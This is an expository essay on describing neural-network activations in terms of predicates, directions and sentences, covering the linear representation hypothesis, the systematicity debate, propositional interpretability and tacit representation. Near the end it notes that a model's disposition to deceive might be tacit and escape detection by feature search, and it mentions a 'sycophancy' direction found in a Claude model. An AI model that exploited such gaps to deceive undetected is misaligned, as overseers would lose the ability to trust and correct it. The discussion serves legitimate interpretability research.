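# Describing the internal representations of neural networks: symbolic, predicate-based and distributed formats compared

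## Predicates, extensions and activation vectors

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Its intermediate results exist only as lists of numbers. People instead describe things with words that are true of some items and false of others, as when they say that a picture shows a bird or that a sentence is in French. Much of interpretability research, the study of how networks produce their outputs, aims to translate the numbers into such words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to Minsky and Papert, who asked in 1969 which predicates particular network designs could represent, and to Hinton, who showed in 1986 that networks can learn codes that spread one concept over many numbers. Researchers have not settled what this translation loses or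 whether a notation other than words would lose less.

### Activation vectors and units

An *activation vector* is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and every layer produces one activation vector per token. Each coordinate of the vector is a *unit*, also called a neuron. A layer of 4,000 units places each token at a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. A *direction* in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the units. Each unit's axis is one direction, and there are infinitely many others.

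It would be convenient if each unit stood for one thing, because anyone with access to the network can print out a unit's value. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, explain that there is reason to expect this only where the network treats the axes of the units differently from other directions. It does so only where it applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a running total called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. No operation there singles out the axes, as Barez and colleagues point out. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and get the same computation with different values on every unit. Even in layers with meaningful axes, many units respond to things that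 seem to have nothing in common. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a unit that is active for images of both cats and cars.

### Predicates, and what a cut does to a graded value

A *predicate* is an expression that is true or false of an item, such as "is a bird". Its *extension* is the set of items of which it is true. Its *intension* is the condition or sense that determines this set, including for items nobody has encountered yet. *Tumbug* (2024) reproduces a 1975 passage in which Woods uses the example of "red". The extension is the set of red things, and the intension is an abstract entity "which in some sense characterizes what it means to be red". Two expressions can have different intensions but the same extension. For example, "the Evening Star" and "the Morning Star" have different senses but both refer to Venus. Logicians make the distinction precise by considering other ways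 the world could have been. *The Arabic Ontology* (2022), following Guarino, defines an intension as a function that takes each possible state of affairs and returns the set of items that fall under the concept in that state. Under this definition, two concepts are the same only if their functions return the same set for every possible state.

In this invented example, one unit in an image network gives the values below for five animals, and a unit in a later layer passes on only the amount by which the first unit's value exceeds 0.7.

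| Animal | Value of the unit | "Is a bird" (cut at 0.5) | Later unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.90 | true | 0.20 |
| Sparrow | 0.85 | true | 0.15 |
| Penguin | 0.55 | true | 0 |
| Bat | 0.40 | false | 0 |
| Trout | 0.05 | false | 0 |

A cut at 0.5 yields the extension {robin, sparrow, penguin}, which the label "is a bird" seems to fit well, but it discards the order of the activations and the distances between them. The penguin's activation is 0.15 away from the bat's and 0.35 away from the robin's, yet the label groups the penguin with the robin. The later unit responds to the robin but not to the penguin, and someone who knew only that both animals are birds would have to predict the same response to both.

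A different cutoff partly solves the problem. At 0.7 the extension is {robin, sparrow}, which "is a perching bird" would describe, and this predicate correctly predicts when the later unit responds, though not how strongly. Four cutoffs separate all five animals. A predicate can also cover an interval. *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (2021) represents "dark red" as an interval on a colour scale, and in the table the interval from 0.5 to 0.7 contains only the penguin. With enough cutoffs ("above 0.70", "above 0.71"), predicates can recover the number to any precision, but they are then a clumsy way of writing it. Predicates can therefore capture a graded value in principle, but not with the short list that people want.

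The second gap is between the extension and the name. "Feathered" has the same extension here as "has a beak or bill", because both are true of the robin, the sparrow and the penguin and false of the bat and the trout. The table gives no reason to prefer either name until someone adds a platypus, which has a bill but no feathers. An activation of 0.6 for the platypus would rule out "feathered", and 0.2 would rule out "has a beak or bill". Other predicates will fit all six animals equally well, and a seventh animal may separate those. A researcher who tests a unit on a finite set of inputs observes at most an extension over that set, but by labelling the unit, the researcher attributes an intension to it.

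The penguin's value of 0.55 might reflect how typical a bird it is or how clear the photograph was, and these two readings lead to different predictions for a blurry photograph of a robin. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) warns against assuming that the size of a response always measures how much of the property the input has, so 0.55 may not mean "55 percent bird".

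### Local and distributed codes, context and binding

The bird unit is a simple case because one number represents the property. Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), in *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, call a code *local* when each symbol has its own coordinate. With six symbols, "mouse" becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the next symbol has its 1 in the second place. Such a vector is easy to read, but it grows with the vocabulary and makes every pair of symbols equally different. In a *distributed representation*, each item involves many units and each unit is involved in many items. Their toy version describes a symbol by its number of vowels, consonants and non-alphabetic characters, so "mouse" becomes (3, 2, 0) and "a" becomes (1, 0, 0). This code uses three numbers instead of six and gives similar words similar vectors. Even with only six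 symbols, though, the opening and closing brackets both become (0, 0, 1), so no later step can distinguish them.

Each number in the toy code has a plain meaning, but the numbers in a trained network's activation vectors may not. Ferrone and Zanzotto therefore distinguish *human-interpretable* vectors, in which every coordinate means something, from vectors that are merely *decodable*, where some procedure can recover the symbols from the vector as a whole. A code can be fully decodable even if no single unit has a clear meaning.

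A language model's activation vector for a word, some layers in, also depends on the surrounding words. Barez and colleagues use the word "bank" to show that one may need the sentence to decide whether the concept present is a financial institution or the side of a river. A predicate for such a vector has to be true or false of a particular occurrence of the word in a particular sentence. Its extension is then a set of occurrences, which nobody can list in advance.

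*Binding* is the recording of which item fills which position. Adding word vectors together can lose this information. If "cats", "chase" and "dogs" have the local codes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (1, 1, 1). A list of simple predicates loses it too, because "mentions cats", "mentions dogs" and "mentions chasing" are true of both sentences. Logic distinguishes the chaser from the chased with a two-place predicate, *chase*(cats, dogs), whose places have an order. A sequence of vectors preserves the distinction by keeping each word's vector separate. A tensor product representation preserves it within a single vector, by multiplying each word's vector by a vector for its position and adding the results.

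### Content and format

The word "feature" has blurred the distinction between what a state is about and how someone writes it down. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use it for a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the *vehicle* of a representation and the second its *content*. From here on, *feature* means the vehicle, that is, whatever part of an activation vector (a unit, a direction or a larger structure) an analysis treats as standing for one property. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causally relevant to the concept's expression in the network's behaviour.

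The choice of predicates can greatly affect what researchers find in the same network. Nanda and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from activation vectors, on a language model that had learned from records of the game Othello. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes distinguished "this stone is black" from "this stone is white" with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. Accuracy reached 99 percent at the fourth layer when the probes instead distinguished "this stone is mine" from "this stone is yours", where "mine" refers to the player about to move. Given whose turn it is, the two vocabularies carry the same information about the board. But a black stone is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so its colour depends on both whose stone it is and whose turn it is, a combination that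 no single weighted sum can compute. Someone who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the model did not clearly represent the board.

One can also state precisely what it would mean for numbers to have content without explaining how they acquired it. In *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) let the whole vector refer to an object and assign a property to each position, so that the number at a position is the value of that property for that occurrence of the object. This extends intension and extension to vectors and allows properties to hold by degrees. Their account specifies how an assignment of properties to positions would have to behave as the network transforms its vectors. It does not find the assignment, which can be hard, as the cat-and-car unit shows. Giunti and Garavaglia also explicitly set aside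 the question of what makes a state represent anything at all.

### The linear representation hypothesis

If properties do not sit on single units, directions are the next candidate. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that an activation vector is approximately a sum of directions, one for each property present:

h ≈ c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + cₖeₖ

Here h is the activation vector, eᵢ is the direction for property i, and cᵢ is a number measuring how strongly that property is present. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) splits the idea into two claims, that adding directions combines concepts and that the scale of a direction gives the concept's intensity.

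Take a layer with two units. Let the direction for "bird" be (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for "small" be (−0.6, 0.8), which are at right angles and have length 1. A robin with 0.9 of the first and 0.5 of the second gets

0.9 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.42, 0.94).

A penguin with a "bird" value of 0.55 and a size value of 0.1 has the activation vector (0.38, 0.41). The first unit's activation is nearly the same for the robin and the penguin, though their "bird" values are far apart, and neither unit represents "bird" or size alone. Both values can still be recovered using the directions. Multiplying the robin's vector by the "bird" direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products gives its "bird" value, 0.42 × 0.8 + 0.94 × 0.6 = 0.9.

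This way of reading separates the properties because the directions are at right angles. If they overlap, with e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0.6, 0.8), reading along e₁ gives c₁ + 0.6c₂, which mixes the two properties. Getting c₁ alone requires reading along (1, −0.75), a direction about 37 degrees away from the one that stores it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the storing and reading directions for one feature can be almost at right angles, unless both vectors are required to have a length near 1. So "the direction for bird" may mean either the direction that stores the feature or the one that reads it. Overlap is unavoidable under superposition, where a network stores more features than it has units. Sparse autoencoders try to undo superposition.

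The name "linear representation hypothesis" also covers several claims that need different evidence. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) separates the claim that a representation is a sum of directions from two others. One is that a relation is a constant displacement, so that the step from "king" to "queen" equals the step from "man" to "woman". The other is only that a linear probe can read a property. Evidence for the displacement claim depends heavily on the test. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75 percent on one collection of analogies and under 30 percent on a larger one. They also count 16 papers that used the hypothesis's name by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis to justify a method.

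The strength of the hypothesis also depends on whether it covers all features or only some. The strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some language models place around a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is well supported, but Lee and colleagues object that it is very hard to refute, because it allows for exceptions, and that a success with one property doesn't show whether the next property or model will behave the same way. They would state a separate claim for each combination of model, layer, property and set of test inputs. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that is useful in some settings, which fits the evidence better than calling it a law.

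### Four questions for any format

The same activation vector can be described in different formats, such as a list of predicates, a sum of directions, a sentence or a logical formula. These formats can be compared using four questions.

1. Does the description recover the state?
2. Does it predict what later layers and the output do?
3. Does it hold when someone intervenes on the state?
4. Is it short enough to read?

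To test recovery, one rebuilds the activation vector from the description alone and measures the error. Barez and colleagues divide the squared error by that of always guessing the average, and call the result unexplained variance. In the bird table, the best reconstruction from "is a bird" replaces each value with its group's average, about 0.77 for the three birds and 0.225 for the other two. This leaves 27 percent of the variance unexplained.

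The cut at 0.7 leaves the same 27 percent, but only "is a perching bird" predicts when the later unit responds. Two descriptions can therefore recover the state equally well but differ in how well they predict later responses, because the part of the state a description loses can matter more than the amount. One direct test of prediction is to put the rebuilt vectors back into the network and measure how far its performance falls.

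An *intervention* changes an internal state and observes what the network then does. For example, raising the penguin's first unit from 0.55 to 0.9 raises the later unit from 0 to 0.20. "Is a bird" is true both before and after the change, so that description implies that the later unit should stay the same. Interventions are also the main protection against mistaking a feature that merely accompanies the cause for the cause itself. Barez and colleagues look for three results: removing the feature should damage the behaviour, keeping it while disabling the rest should preserve the behaviour, and unrelated behaviours should stay much the same.

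Without a limit on length, anyone could answer the first three questions by printing out the whole vector. But brevity alone is a poor measure, since a short label can mislead. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much more accurately people predict the network's behaviour with the explanation than without it. They also ask that findings hold under a new random seed or a paraphrased input. None of the four questions covers this requirement, but it affects how much the answers to all of them can be trusted. If a label appears in one run of an analysis but not in the next, a good score in the first run is weak evidence about the network.

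## Philosophical arguments about stating a network's content in sentences

A label such as "is a bird" applies one predicate to one item. Much of what people want to know about a network takes a whole sentence to state, because it concerns who did what to whom, or what the system is trying to achieve. In the 1980s, philosophers debating *connectionism*, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks, began to argue about whether anything in a network corresponds to the structure of a sentence. Most of them cared more about human minds than about machines. But they had to ask what in a system that computes with activation vectors could correspond to a sentence, and anyone who translates such vectors into sentences faces the same question.

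### Systematic thought and its constituents

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks represent things. In the models they discussed, each node had a label that gave the content of the network's state when that node was active. But they argued that these representations lacked structure, and that only classical systems, which operate on strings of symbols as a computer program does, are committed to representations built out of meaningful parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas restate the argument in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026).

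1. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". There are no *punctate* minds, which grasp the first sentence and are baffled by the second.
2. This regularity, called *systematicity*, is a basic fact about thought and no coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. A symbolic system explains it. The first thought is a formula, I(a, b, c), which contains the relation I and the terms a, b and c as parts. A system that builds this formula from its parts can build I(b, c, a) as well.
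4. A network can have a state for the first sentence without having states for Ann, Bill or introducing. Nothing in its design guarantees a state for the second.
5. Therefore a network either implements a symbolic system, and then the symbols do the explaining, or it leaves systematicity unexplained.

*Systematicity redux* states the conclusion as a dilemma for connectionist theories. A theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a "language of thought" (an inner code with its own words and grammar) is not an alternative to a language of thought.

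The third premise holds only by default. One could write a grammar in which only *a* may come first, which would block *I(b, c, a)*. But that grammar needs an extra rule, and someone would have to explain why the mind has it.

Suppose that every mind in some population has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could store them as four unrelated activation vectors, and Goodale and Mascarenhas allow that this is probably the most efficient way to do it. But the only way to explain why all these minds have these four sentences and no others is to analyse the sentences into a, b and R. So a network can be translatable sentence by sentence even though its states do not have the structure of sentences. Each of the four vectors has a correct translation, but no part of any vector corresponds to a, so an experimenter could not replace a with b inside a vector.

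In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that a network had met the challenge. They trained a transformer on many miniature languages in which some invented words name coloured discs and others are instructions, such as "repeat this three times". The network receives a few worked examples from a new language and then has to interpret a new combination of words. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version that Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. They generated 100 random strings and tested each under every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51, always wrong on 25, and inconsistent on the other 24. One colour appeared in the examples only by itself. On one string, the network's accuracy was 62 percent when that colour was green and 16 percent when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples raised these figures to 73 and 41 percent,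 although the order of the examples carries no information. The network could learn to repeat something two to eight times, the range used in training, but not once or nine times.

These failures come from one network on one task, so they are weak evidence about large models. But Goodale and Mascarenhas's main objection applies even to a network that makes no mistakes. In their view, such a network would display systematicity without explaining it, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for an explanation.

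In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between computational and algorithmic explanations. A *computational* explanation describes the problem a system solves and its ideal solution. An *algorithmic* explanation describes the processes and representations the system uses to approximate that solution. They argue that the case for symbols at the algorithmic level rested on people's ability to combine ideas freely, produce new sentences and learn from little data. Neural networks now show comparable abilities when researchers hold them to the same standards. For instance, about 67 percent of the sentences that the language model GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. They conclude that such abilities no longer show that the mechanism is symbolic,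 but that symbols still describe the problem, because these networks learned from text, code and mathematics, which symbolic systems generated.

Griffiths and colleagues concede that neural networks are still not fully systematic. A misspelling or a change in capitalisation can alter how a language model behaves, and training a new network on perfectly systematic data does not by itself make it generalise systematically. They add that people are not perfectly systematic either, so a network that only approximates rules may be a better model of human thinking than the rules themselves.

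The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that a network might implement a systematic language as a plain list, provided some level of analysis contains the symbols. Griffiths and colleagues supply such a level, but locate it in the task the network learned. This explains systematicity if the question is why networks trained on human language behave fairly systematically, but not if the question is why punctate minds are impossible, since a network trained on peculiar enough data could presumably be one.

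If symbols describe only the problem a network solves, a symbolic sentence can predict the network's output without naming any part of its activation vectors. In interpretability research, such a description would predict outputs well but would not identify anything an experimenter could intervene on. Griffiths and colleagues do not rule out that some networks implement symbols internally, but they ask for evidence from inside the network.

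### Constituents that change with context

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, accepted that a network's states can have constituents but denied that these constituents are symbols. The numbers in his models stand for features finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use to describe a task. In his best-known illustration, subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee should leave a representation of coffee. The same subtraction can be done with a can of coffee and an empty can.

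| Feature | Cup with coffee, minus cup | Can of coffee, minus can |
|---|---|---|
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 |
| Brown granules | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 1 |

Both columns could be called "the representation of coffee", but they match on only one of the four features. The coffee pattern is not a symbol, because a symbol has the same form wherever it occurs and the coffee pattern varies. The coffee patterns are instead related by family resemblance. Using the single word "coffee" for all of them therefore gives only an approximate description, useful for some purposes, of a process that works on the finer features.

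Fodor and Pylyshyn had already objected that features smaller than concepts are not especially connectionist. Classical theorists had analysed speech sounds, visual scenes and word meanings into such features for years, so the existence of these features favours neither architecture. The objection is fair, and the table suggests another, because every row is itself a predicate and "burnt smell" means the same in both columns. The example therefore counts against predicates the size of everyday words but not against smaller ones. Smaller predicates are harder to read, however. "Brown liquid touching porcelain" has the cup built into it, and a vocabulary that includes context in this way needs a separate entry for each kind of container.

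The example points to a possible problem for the linear representation hypothesis, since there may be no single direction for coffee. A researcher who averages over many contexts will still find a direction, but it will represent only what the coffee patterns have in common. In the table that is mainly the burnt smell, so labeling the direction "coffee" would overstate what it represents.

In 1990, Timothy van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality, which weakens the fourth premise of the systematicity argument. In *concatenative* compositionality, the parts of an expression are physically present whenever the expression is, as the word "cats" is present in the written sentence "cats chase dogs". *Functional* compositionality requires only reliable, general procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering them. A code that represents each sentence as a single number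 can be functionally compositional without being concatenative. Let cats be 1, chase be 2 and dogs be 3, and use these numbers as exponents of the first three primes. "Cats chase dogs" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250, and "dogs chase cats" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. Factoring 2,250 recovers all three words and their order, although none of its digits stands for cats. Tensor product representations also have functional compositionality, so a network can represent structured sentences systematically without containing their words as separate pieces.

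Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in the same year that a constituent that is not physically present cannot cause anything, and so cannot explain what a mind does next. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* holds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that their conclusion survives the counterexamples that van Gelder and others put forward. Contrary to Fodor and McLaughlin's claim, some experiments suggest that structure can have causal effects even when its parts cannot be located in the code. In these experiments, networks were trained to perform grammatical operations directly on compressed codes, without unpacking them first.

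The dispute matters for interpretability because the researcher, rather than the network, may be doing the unpacking. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Similarly, a probe that reads a sentence's parts from an activation vector shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can therefore test Fodor and McLaughlin's requirement that constituents have causal effects by changing the recovered constituent and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

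### Propositional modularity

Even if the constituents are settled and every sentence has a clear meaning, a network may not store each thing it has learned as a separate item. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that some networks do not, and that everyday psychology assumes that people do.

People explain each other's actions by picking out individual beliefs. Alice may have gone to her office to talk to her research assistant and not to send email, even though she also wanted to send some and knew she could do it there. For this explanation to be true, her beliefs and desires must be separate enough for one set to cause the trip while the other plays no part in causing it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon called this assumption *propositional modularity*. It holds that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meanings that one can state, and play causal roles in producing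 behaviour and other beliefs.

They then trained a small network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The inputs encoded 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur" and "cats have gills", and the network learned to mark each one as true or false. A second network learned the same 16 and one more, "fish have eggs". The second network's weights differed from the first's throughout, and no identifiable portion of the difference was the new belief. Every weight took part in every answer. From this they argued:

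1. Everyday psychology treats beliefs as functionally discrete causes.
2. In networks of this type, no discrete part carries a single proposition, because the same weights store all of them together.
3. Therefore, if networks of this type are correct models of human memory, people do not have beliefs as everyday psychology understands them.

The conclusion is conditional, and they did not claim to know whether the condition holds.

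Andy Clark replied that they had looked at the wrong level of description. Two networks with quite different weights can turn out to be alike under *cluster analysis*. The analyst records the hidden units' activation vector for every input, joins the two nearest vectors, replaces them with their average, and repeats this until all the vectors are joined in one tree. For NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, the tree separated vowels from consonants and then divided each group further. Versions that had started from different random weights produced much the same tree. If the tree captures how a network sorts its inputs, descriptions such as "treats this as a vowel" are about something real, even though no single weight corresponds to them.

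Ramsey, Stich and Garon had anticipated an appeal to activation vectors and objected that such vectors last only as long as the input does, whereas a person goes on believing that dogs have fur while asleep. Cluster analysis also recovers only categories, which correspond to predicates, while the story about Alice requires individual propositions. A tree that groups the statements about dogs together would not show which of two beliefs about dogs caused a given answer. Clark's reply does show that a network with scattered weights can still have describable structure, but it does not establish propositional modularity.

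Researchers have since searched for single facts in far larger networks. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews the best-known attempt, in which Meng and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-J completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They corrupted the activation vectors for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original vectors one location at a time to see which brought the answer back. Apart from the last step before the output, restoring a middle layer was most effective. When they altered that layer so that the model produced "Rome" instead, it also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

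Meng and colleagues located something more specific than a belief about where a tower stands, and closer to a tendency to continue certain phrases in a certain way. Their edit looks like a change to a single belief, as propositional modularity requires, but the edited model does not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Such edits also depend on the words used, since the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. Large networks may therefore be somewhat more modular than the toy network of 1990 without having modules that correspond to sentences.

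### Propositional attitudes and thought logging

Chalmers nevertheless thinks that interpretability should aim at sentences. A *proposition* is what a sentence such as "it is hot outside" expresses, and a *propositional attitude* is a relation to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it or giving it a probability of one half. He argues that concepts alone do not determine a proposition. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. A proposition also does not determine an attitude, because a system that believes a war has broken out will act differently from one whose goal is for a war to break out. Anyone who wants to predict a system's actions from what it represents therefore needs to know both the proposition and the attitude. Chalmers calls the search for propositional attitudes *propositional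 interpretability*, and contrasts it with *conceptual interpretability*, which only identifies the active concepts.

Chalmers's practical goal is *thought logging*. A thought logger would take facts about a network's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, and print the system's attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with probability 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts that move as a goal and then makes it. A complete log is impossible, since a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at the time and would be found in activation vectors. *Dispositional* attitudes, such as a belief that persists during sleep, would be stored in the weights. Ideally, the log would also record which earlier attitudes led to which later ones, and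 the mechanism behind each.

In 1974 David Lewis posed a similar problem, asking how someone who knew every physical fact about a man named Karl could work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Nobody knows that much about a person, but researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a network, which Chalmers takes as a reason for optimism. They still lack a theory for deriving representational content from those facts. Existing theories rely on two principles. According to the *information* principle, a state represents what it correlates with under suitable conditions. According to the *use* principle, it represents whatever it steers later processing and behaviour towards. Most researchers already apply both informally, the first when they look at which inputs activate a unit and the second when they intervene on it. The information principle seems to work for perceptual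 content but less well for concepts such as democracy or addition, and the use principle often leaves several interpretations open.

Current methods fall well short of logging a network's content in sentences. An ordinary probe must be trained separately for each proposition, on examples already marked true or false, so it cannot find a proposition that nobody thought of. Propositional probes combine names and countries into statements such as "Greg lives in Italy", so they can find propositions that nobody specified in advance, but only within a fixed vocabulary. Sparse autoencoders can produce an open-ended list of features, but they do not show how the features combine. The features' labels can also mislead. Researchers at Anthropic labelled one direction in their model Claude 3 Sonnet "sycophancy", but Chalmers points out that a system can flatter people without having the concept of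 flattery, so the direction may mark a trait of the model rather than something it represents. The reasoning that many models write before answering is already in sentences, but it is often unfaithful to the process that produces the answer, and it leaves much out.

Chalmers does not require a system to have ordinary beliefs and desires. Something like goals and models of the world is enough, and even a thermostat has these in a minimal sense. This lets him postpone the question of whether networks have minds. He would also include states that are not built like sentences, such as a mouse's map of its surroundings, which can be accurate or inaccurate. Their content could be given as a spatial structure or as a set of possible situations. He expects that a log will need new notation for some contents, which English may express badly. He also grants that an account of the algorithm will often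 predict a network's behaviour better than a list of attitudes, but he defends the list because people can follow it and because it gives reasons. These are sizeable concessions, but they are compatible with the idea he keeps, that a network's states have contents which can be right or wrong.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* uses an older philosophical problem to question whether thought logging has a single correct output. W. V. Quine's and Donald Davidson's work suggests that an agent's attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, are whichever ones make the best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. If so, several incompatible sets of attitudes may make equally good sense of them. There would then be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to log, and the output would depend partly on choices the logger's builder made beforehand.

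We can explain the chess program's queen move by a desire to win and a belief that the move wins, or just as well by a desire to lose and a belief that the move loses. Looking inside the program helps to choose between these readings. Suppose some activation rises in positions that are in fact good for the program, and changing it changes which moves the program prefers. The second reading then survives only if the program is wrong about nearly every position, and most interpreters would reject such a reading. But the objection is that they would be relying on a rule they brought themselves, that a system's beliefs should be mostly true. The proposed remedy is either to give up the view that attitudes are whatever makes best sense of the agent, or to defend strict constraints that single out one reading.

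Chalmers has a partial answer, because he does not restrict the evidence to behaviour, and a theory that combined information with use would exclude many rival interpretations, though how many would remain is unknown. Examining internal states would still leave some indeterminacy, because on widely held views what a state is about depends on its surroundings. On these views, a creature with the same internal states as ours, on a planet with a different clear liquid, would not be thinking about water. Chalmers would either include the environment in the evidence or settle for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

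Labels on units have a similar problem, since "feathered" and "has a beak or bill" fitted the same tested animals. The problem is worse for attitudes because an error in the belief column can cancel an error in the desire column. A thought log should therefore include the assumptions used to produce it, and entries that stay the same when those assumptions change deserve more trust.

### Tacit representation and the strong feature hypothesis

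All of these proposals look for a state that a sentence could describe. In the 1970s, Daniel Dennett gave an example of a true and useful sentence that does not correspond to any such state. The designer of a chess program said of a rival program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. An opponent can use this remark to predict the rival's play and plan to chase the queen around the board. Yet the rival's code contains no rule like "get the queen out early". The habit results from many other rules working together. Philosophers call such a representation *tacit*. In an *explicit* representation, a particular part of the system stands for the content.

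Dennett also argued that some representation has to be tacit. A chess player who decides how to move a knight by consulting an inner statement of the rule must then apply that statement to the board. If applying it required a second inner statement about how to apply the first, the second would require a third, and so on without end. At some point the system must behave in the right way without consulting anything.

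A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, turned this argument against their own field in a 2024 essay. The target was the "strong feature hypothesis", which one can set out as an argument:

1. A network represents everything it computes with as directions in its activation space.
2. Each of these directions has a single meaning that a person can understand.
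3. Therefore a large enough catalogue of directions and their meanings describes the whole computation.

The first premise is the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. The second, which the essay calls the monosemanticity assumption, is independent of the first, since a network might work entirely with directions that make no sense to people. Few researchers state the conclusion outright, but according to the essay, it is implied in proposals to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one.

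Several of the essay's objections concern the second premise. What counts as one meaning is unclear, because "dog" could be a simple concept or a combination of "greyhound", "poodle" and other breeds. A direction might also function like the counter in a program's loop, which has a clear role in the program but matches nothing in the input or output. Meaning can also depend on use. In small language models, the author found directions that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural within one grammatical task. The inputs that most strongly activated these directions suggested something narrower, so a label based on those inputs would have missed this role.

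A larger dictionary doesn't solve these problems and can create new ones. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, an overlarge dictionary may learn nine entries, one for each coloured shape, which hides how the network combines colour and shape. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one entry for every training example would cover them all without explaining anything about the network.

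Tacit representation counts against the first premise. A researcher who finds that a network recognises Arabic using an "Arabic" direction knows where the result appears, but not how the network arrived at it. The same label could apply to a direction that responds only to the letters of the alphabet and to one that also responds to grammar. A clearer example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it prefers one move because a long search favoured it, there may be no place in the system that represents the reason, although the preference itself must be explicit somewhere, since the program acts on it. Goals might also be tacit. Many animals behave as if they aimed to maximise their descendants, but they do this through many separate habits, and nothing in them represents that aim.

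In a later review of the essay, its author judged that the argument was right but too cautious, and that the title should have called the hypothesis wrong. The author now thought the regress had always been fatal to any version of the hypothesis that includes the second premise. The regress is that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, one can ask how the feature understands the concept. It seemed more defensible to claim only that directions are the main internal format, whatever they may mean, but the author still doubted this.

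The regress shows that a labelled direction cannot by itself amount to understanding, and that an explanation must at some point describe processes instead of further representations, but it does not show that any particular intermediate result lacks a direction or that its direction lacks a clear meaning. A defender of the catalogue could accept the regress, hold that each direction gets its meaning from what activates it and what it affects, and record both in the catalogue. The catalogue would then describe a mechanism, with sentences attached to some of its parts. The loop counter and the search in AlphaZero are harder for the defender, because they suggest that some parts would have no entry that makes sense by itself. How common such parts are in language models is an empirical question.

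Readers of the essay doubted that anyone could settle whether the strong linear hypothesis is true. One commented that there may be a conceptual but no observable difference between the hypothesis being false and its being true with directions that mean nothing to people. Another asked what experiment could separate the two possibilities even in principle. The author answered that a structure with a clear function that does not decompose into independent directions would count against the hypothesis, and mentioned features with more than one dimension. But the author admitted that a defender could accommodate such cases by loosening the definition of "feature", and that a vague hypothesis is hard to refute. A commenter who had tested at scale whether adding a direction to a model's activations reliably changes its behaviour reported that this worked poorly for many concepts. The commenter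 took this as evidence that the model does not represent those concepts linearly, and hence as weak evidence against the strong linear hypothesis, but did not consider the inference rigorous.

If researchers find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to deception, and confirm by intervention that it affects what the model does, they have good evidence that the model represents deception explicitly. Failing to find such a direction is much weaker evidence that the model will not deceive, because a disposition to deceive could be tacit, like the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early.

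## Formal results on rules and logics as descriptions of networks

The philosophical arguments did not establish how much text it would take to describe a network. For a simple unit, one can prove the length of the shortest description in a given language, and adding or removing one expression from the language can change that length enormously.

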